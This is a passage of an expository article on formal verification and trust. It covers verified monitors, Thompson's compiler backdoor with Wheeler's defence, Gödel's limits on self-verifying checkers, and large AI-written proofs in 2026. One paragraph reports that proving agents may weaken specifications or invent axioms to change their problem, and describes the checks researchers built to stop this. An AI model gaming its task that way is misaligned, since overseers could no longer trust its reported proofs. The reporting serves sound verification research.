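- Verus's standard library and the first stages of its translation from Rust;
- the programs that read input files, most of which have no proof;
- the step that expands answer-set rules before the solver starts;
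- the specifications and their copies for Verus;
- the code that prints verdicts, and the tools that supervise the agents.

The hardware, operating system and build machine are outside the analysis altogether.

The translation from Rust is a weakness. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus that the project used, each of which lets Verus verify a false statement. Certificates don't catch these bugs, because Verus sends Z3 the wrong query and Z3 answers it correctly. The reference checkers don't run on Verus, so they reduce the damage to the project's own results, but they don't protect other programs that people verify with Verus.

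Specifications can also be incomplete. The specification for the four-clause format requires only that accepted certificates be correct. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider, or rejected valid certificates whenever a certain word appeared, would still satisfy it.

Nearly all the agents used the same language model, so they may well have shared blind spots. Isabelle and Verus check the proofs by different means, so this matters more for the specifications and reviews. Philipp therefore suggests bringing in a second family of models.

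A trust manifest would be useful to attach to any attestation a verifier issues. Nobody outside the project currently signs these manifests or ties them to a particular copy of the program.

### Monitors with proofs

Researchers have applied the same approach to monitors. In 2019, Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues published VeriMon, which checks traces against rules about data and time, such as "the agent pays an invoice only if the manager approved that invoice in the last 30 days". They used Isabelle to prove that its verdicts match the definition of the rule language and to generate the program. When they ran it alongside older monitors on random rules and traces, they found errors in MonPoly, an unverified monitor from the same research group.

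The proof covers VeriMon's central algorithm but not the ordinary code that reads the rule and the log. The false claim in the fourth review came from a fault in this kind of code.

NASA's Copilot generates monitors for aircraft and other systems that must respond within a fixed time. An engineer writes a short description of the rule to monitor, and Copilot translates it into a C program. In 2023, Scott, Dodds and colleagues built a tool that checks each translation instead of proving the translator correct once. It proves that the compiled monitor and the original description give the same outputs for the same inputs. The tool relies on a solver for this proof, so it could approve a faulty monitor if the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no mismatch is possible.

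ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, monitors the assumptions behind a proof. It starts from a verified model of a physical system and derives a condition on successive measurements. As long as the measurements meet the condition, the system is behaving as the model allows, and the safety proof applies. In the water tank example, unplanned inflow is at most 3 units a minute. If the level is x before the agent adds u units and x′ a minute later, the condition is

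x + u ≤ x′ ≤ x + u + 3.

When the fallback controller drains 3 units instead, the level must not rise. In minute 5 it rose from 100 to 101, so the monitor would report that the model had failed, but only after the overflow.

VeriPhy, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues in 2018, extends such guarantees down to machine code. A proof about a tank uses exact numbers, but a computer has to round them. VeriPhy calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value, and uses a compiler that has been proven correct. The company would still have to trust that the water gauge is accurate.

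### A backdoor in the compiler

A proof about source code doesn't cover what the compiler does with it. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could contain a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
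3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will now find nothing wrong. But people use the installed compiler to build the next one, which then also contains the backdoor. In the office, such a compiler could recognise the R2 monitor and add a transition that permits payments to one particular account.

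David Wheeler's reply, which he first published in 2005, uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result has different machine code from the installed A, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use that result to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the installed A, byte for byte.

If A has no backdoor and its output is repeatable, the two programs should be identical. A backdoor that is only in the installed A makes them differ, unless T contains a matching one. T can be slow or generally untrustworthy, as long as nobody has prepared it for this attack.

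The reply is partial because it shows only that A matches its source code, which may itself contain a backdoor. It also depends on trusting the computer and the program that compares the files. Philipp's pairs of checkers offer some similar protection, since the two checkers in each pair are built with different compilers and a backdoor in one compiler would affect only one of them.

Another solution is to prove properties of the machine code itself. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete compiled Linux program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. The proof has to cover any backdoor that a compiler might have added to the program. The compiler that built the proof checker is still a concern.

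A shortcut in a proof can also add a compiler to the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used a huge computation to find how many multiplications are needed to multiply two small matrices in binary arithmetic. Lean's kernel would normally check every step, but the proof uses a command called native_decide, which accepts the result of a compiled program. The researchers tested the risk with a toy program compiled from an outdated definition, and Lean accepted a proof of "False", from which anything follows. For their real proof, they repeated a small sample of the computations without using the compiled library.

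"Checked by Lean" can therefore mean different things. Philipp notes that the proofs about Microsoft's encryption library SymCrypt described in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) also rely partly on Lean's compiler.

### Can a verifier prove itself sound?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to having the last verifier prove its own soundness. According to the theorem, a consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

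Suppose a verifier V accepts exactly the valid proofs in T. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if V accepts a proof of it.
2. In particular, T would prove that if V accepts a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
3. T also proves that 0 ≠ 1. It would therefore prove that V never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T can't prove this. So T must be inconsistent.

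A sound verifier of this kind therefore can't prove its own soundness within its own logic. Even if Gödel's theorem didn't rule out such a proof, the proof wouldn't be evidence that the verifier is sound, because an inconsistent logic can prove any statement, including its own soundness.

The limit only prevents a system from proving that the rules of its own logic, at full strength, never lead to a contradiction. It doesn't prevent Isabelle from proving that a monitor for R2 is correct, or that a checker for certificates like the four-clause one is sound, because these proofs need much weaker reasoning than Isabelle's full logic. It also doesn't prevent a system from proving that a program applies the rules of a logic correctly.

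One can prove that a proof checker's logic is sound by using a stronger logic. In 2006, John Harrison did this for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel. He used HOL Light to prove the soundness of a version of its own logic that lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. After adding an axiom that provides larger sets, he proved the soundness of the full logic. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with certain very large sets is consistent. He later wrote a second checker for Lean, in Lean, and began to prove that it follows the rules of that logic.

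These proofs are relative because they rely on a stronger theory, which someone who doubts Lean's logic could also doubt. But they can rule out a missing condition in one rule or a programming mistake in the kernel, which are much more likely than a contradiction in well-studied set theory. In 2022, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues published Candle, a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends down to its machine code.

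### Proof became much cheaper in 2026

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most organisations. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by early September 2026, Claude had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Agents can often complete a proof by trying repeatedly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent received the errors found by the proof checker and could retry a whole proof up to 30 times. It completed every proof in the core of Iris, a demanding framework for verifying programs that do several things at once.

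Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used automatic checks that reject weakened specifications and invented axioms, to stop agents from changing the problem they were given. They also kept their system from finding existing proofs, even in the code's history.

The largest project on ordinary software came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, short programs that developers already use to feed random data into a library. According to Lim and colleagues, the theorem for each of 239 such tests states that the compiled test finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions,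 on every input smaller than 64 MB. This holds for every operating system response and every arrangement of memory that the formal model allows.

Unlike a monitor, the proof can establish that a program eventually finishes. Some tests also check stronger properties, such as that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the theorem then covers these too. The trusted base consists of the tests and theorem statements, the model of the processor and of Linux, and the Rocq proof checker and the platform it runs on. People don't need to read the proofs, which are typically around 600,000 lines long.

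The libraries could still contain memory errors even though the theorem is true. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up library that returns stored data in pieces. Suppose it holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 are left for the second request, but the library checks the request against the original 64 and copies 40 bytes, 16 of them from beyond the end of the data. The theorem covers only the fuzz test, which reads once and so never triggers the bug.

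The proofs also apply only to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V processors, with extra memory checks built in. A company that uses the same library on an x86 server runs a different compiled program, which the proofs don't cover. Claude found hundreds of bugs, and each time it repaired the library and proved the repaired version, so the guarantee doesn't extend to older releases.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of library calls, and have released such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs would cover every program that uses the library correctly, but would be harder to find because the sequence of calls can be any length.

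In November, Google DeepMind applied a system called AlphaProof Code to the messaging service Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. According to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026), the theorems cover selected security guarantees in a small compiled program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They don't cover Signal's whole code library or the app on a user's phone.

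DeepMind also tested whether the security properties were strong enough to exclude known mistakes. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that in both cases the system proved the altered version was insecure. An empty specification would have allowed both bugs.
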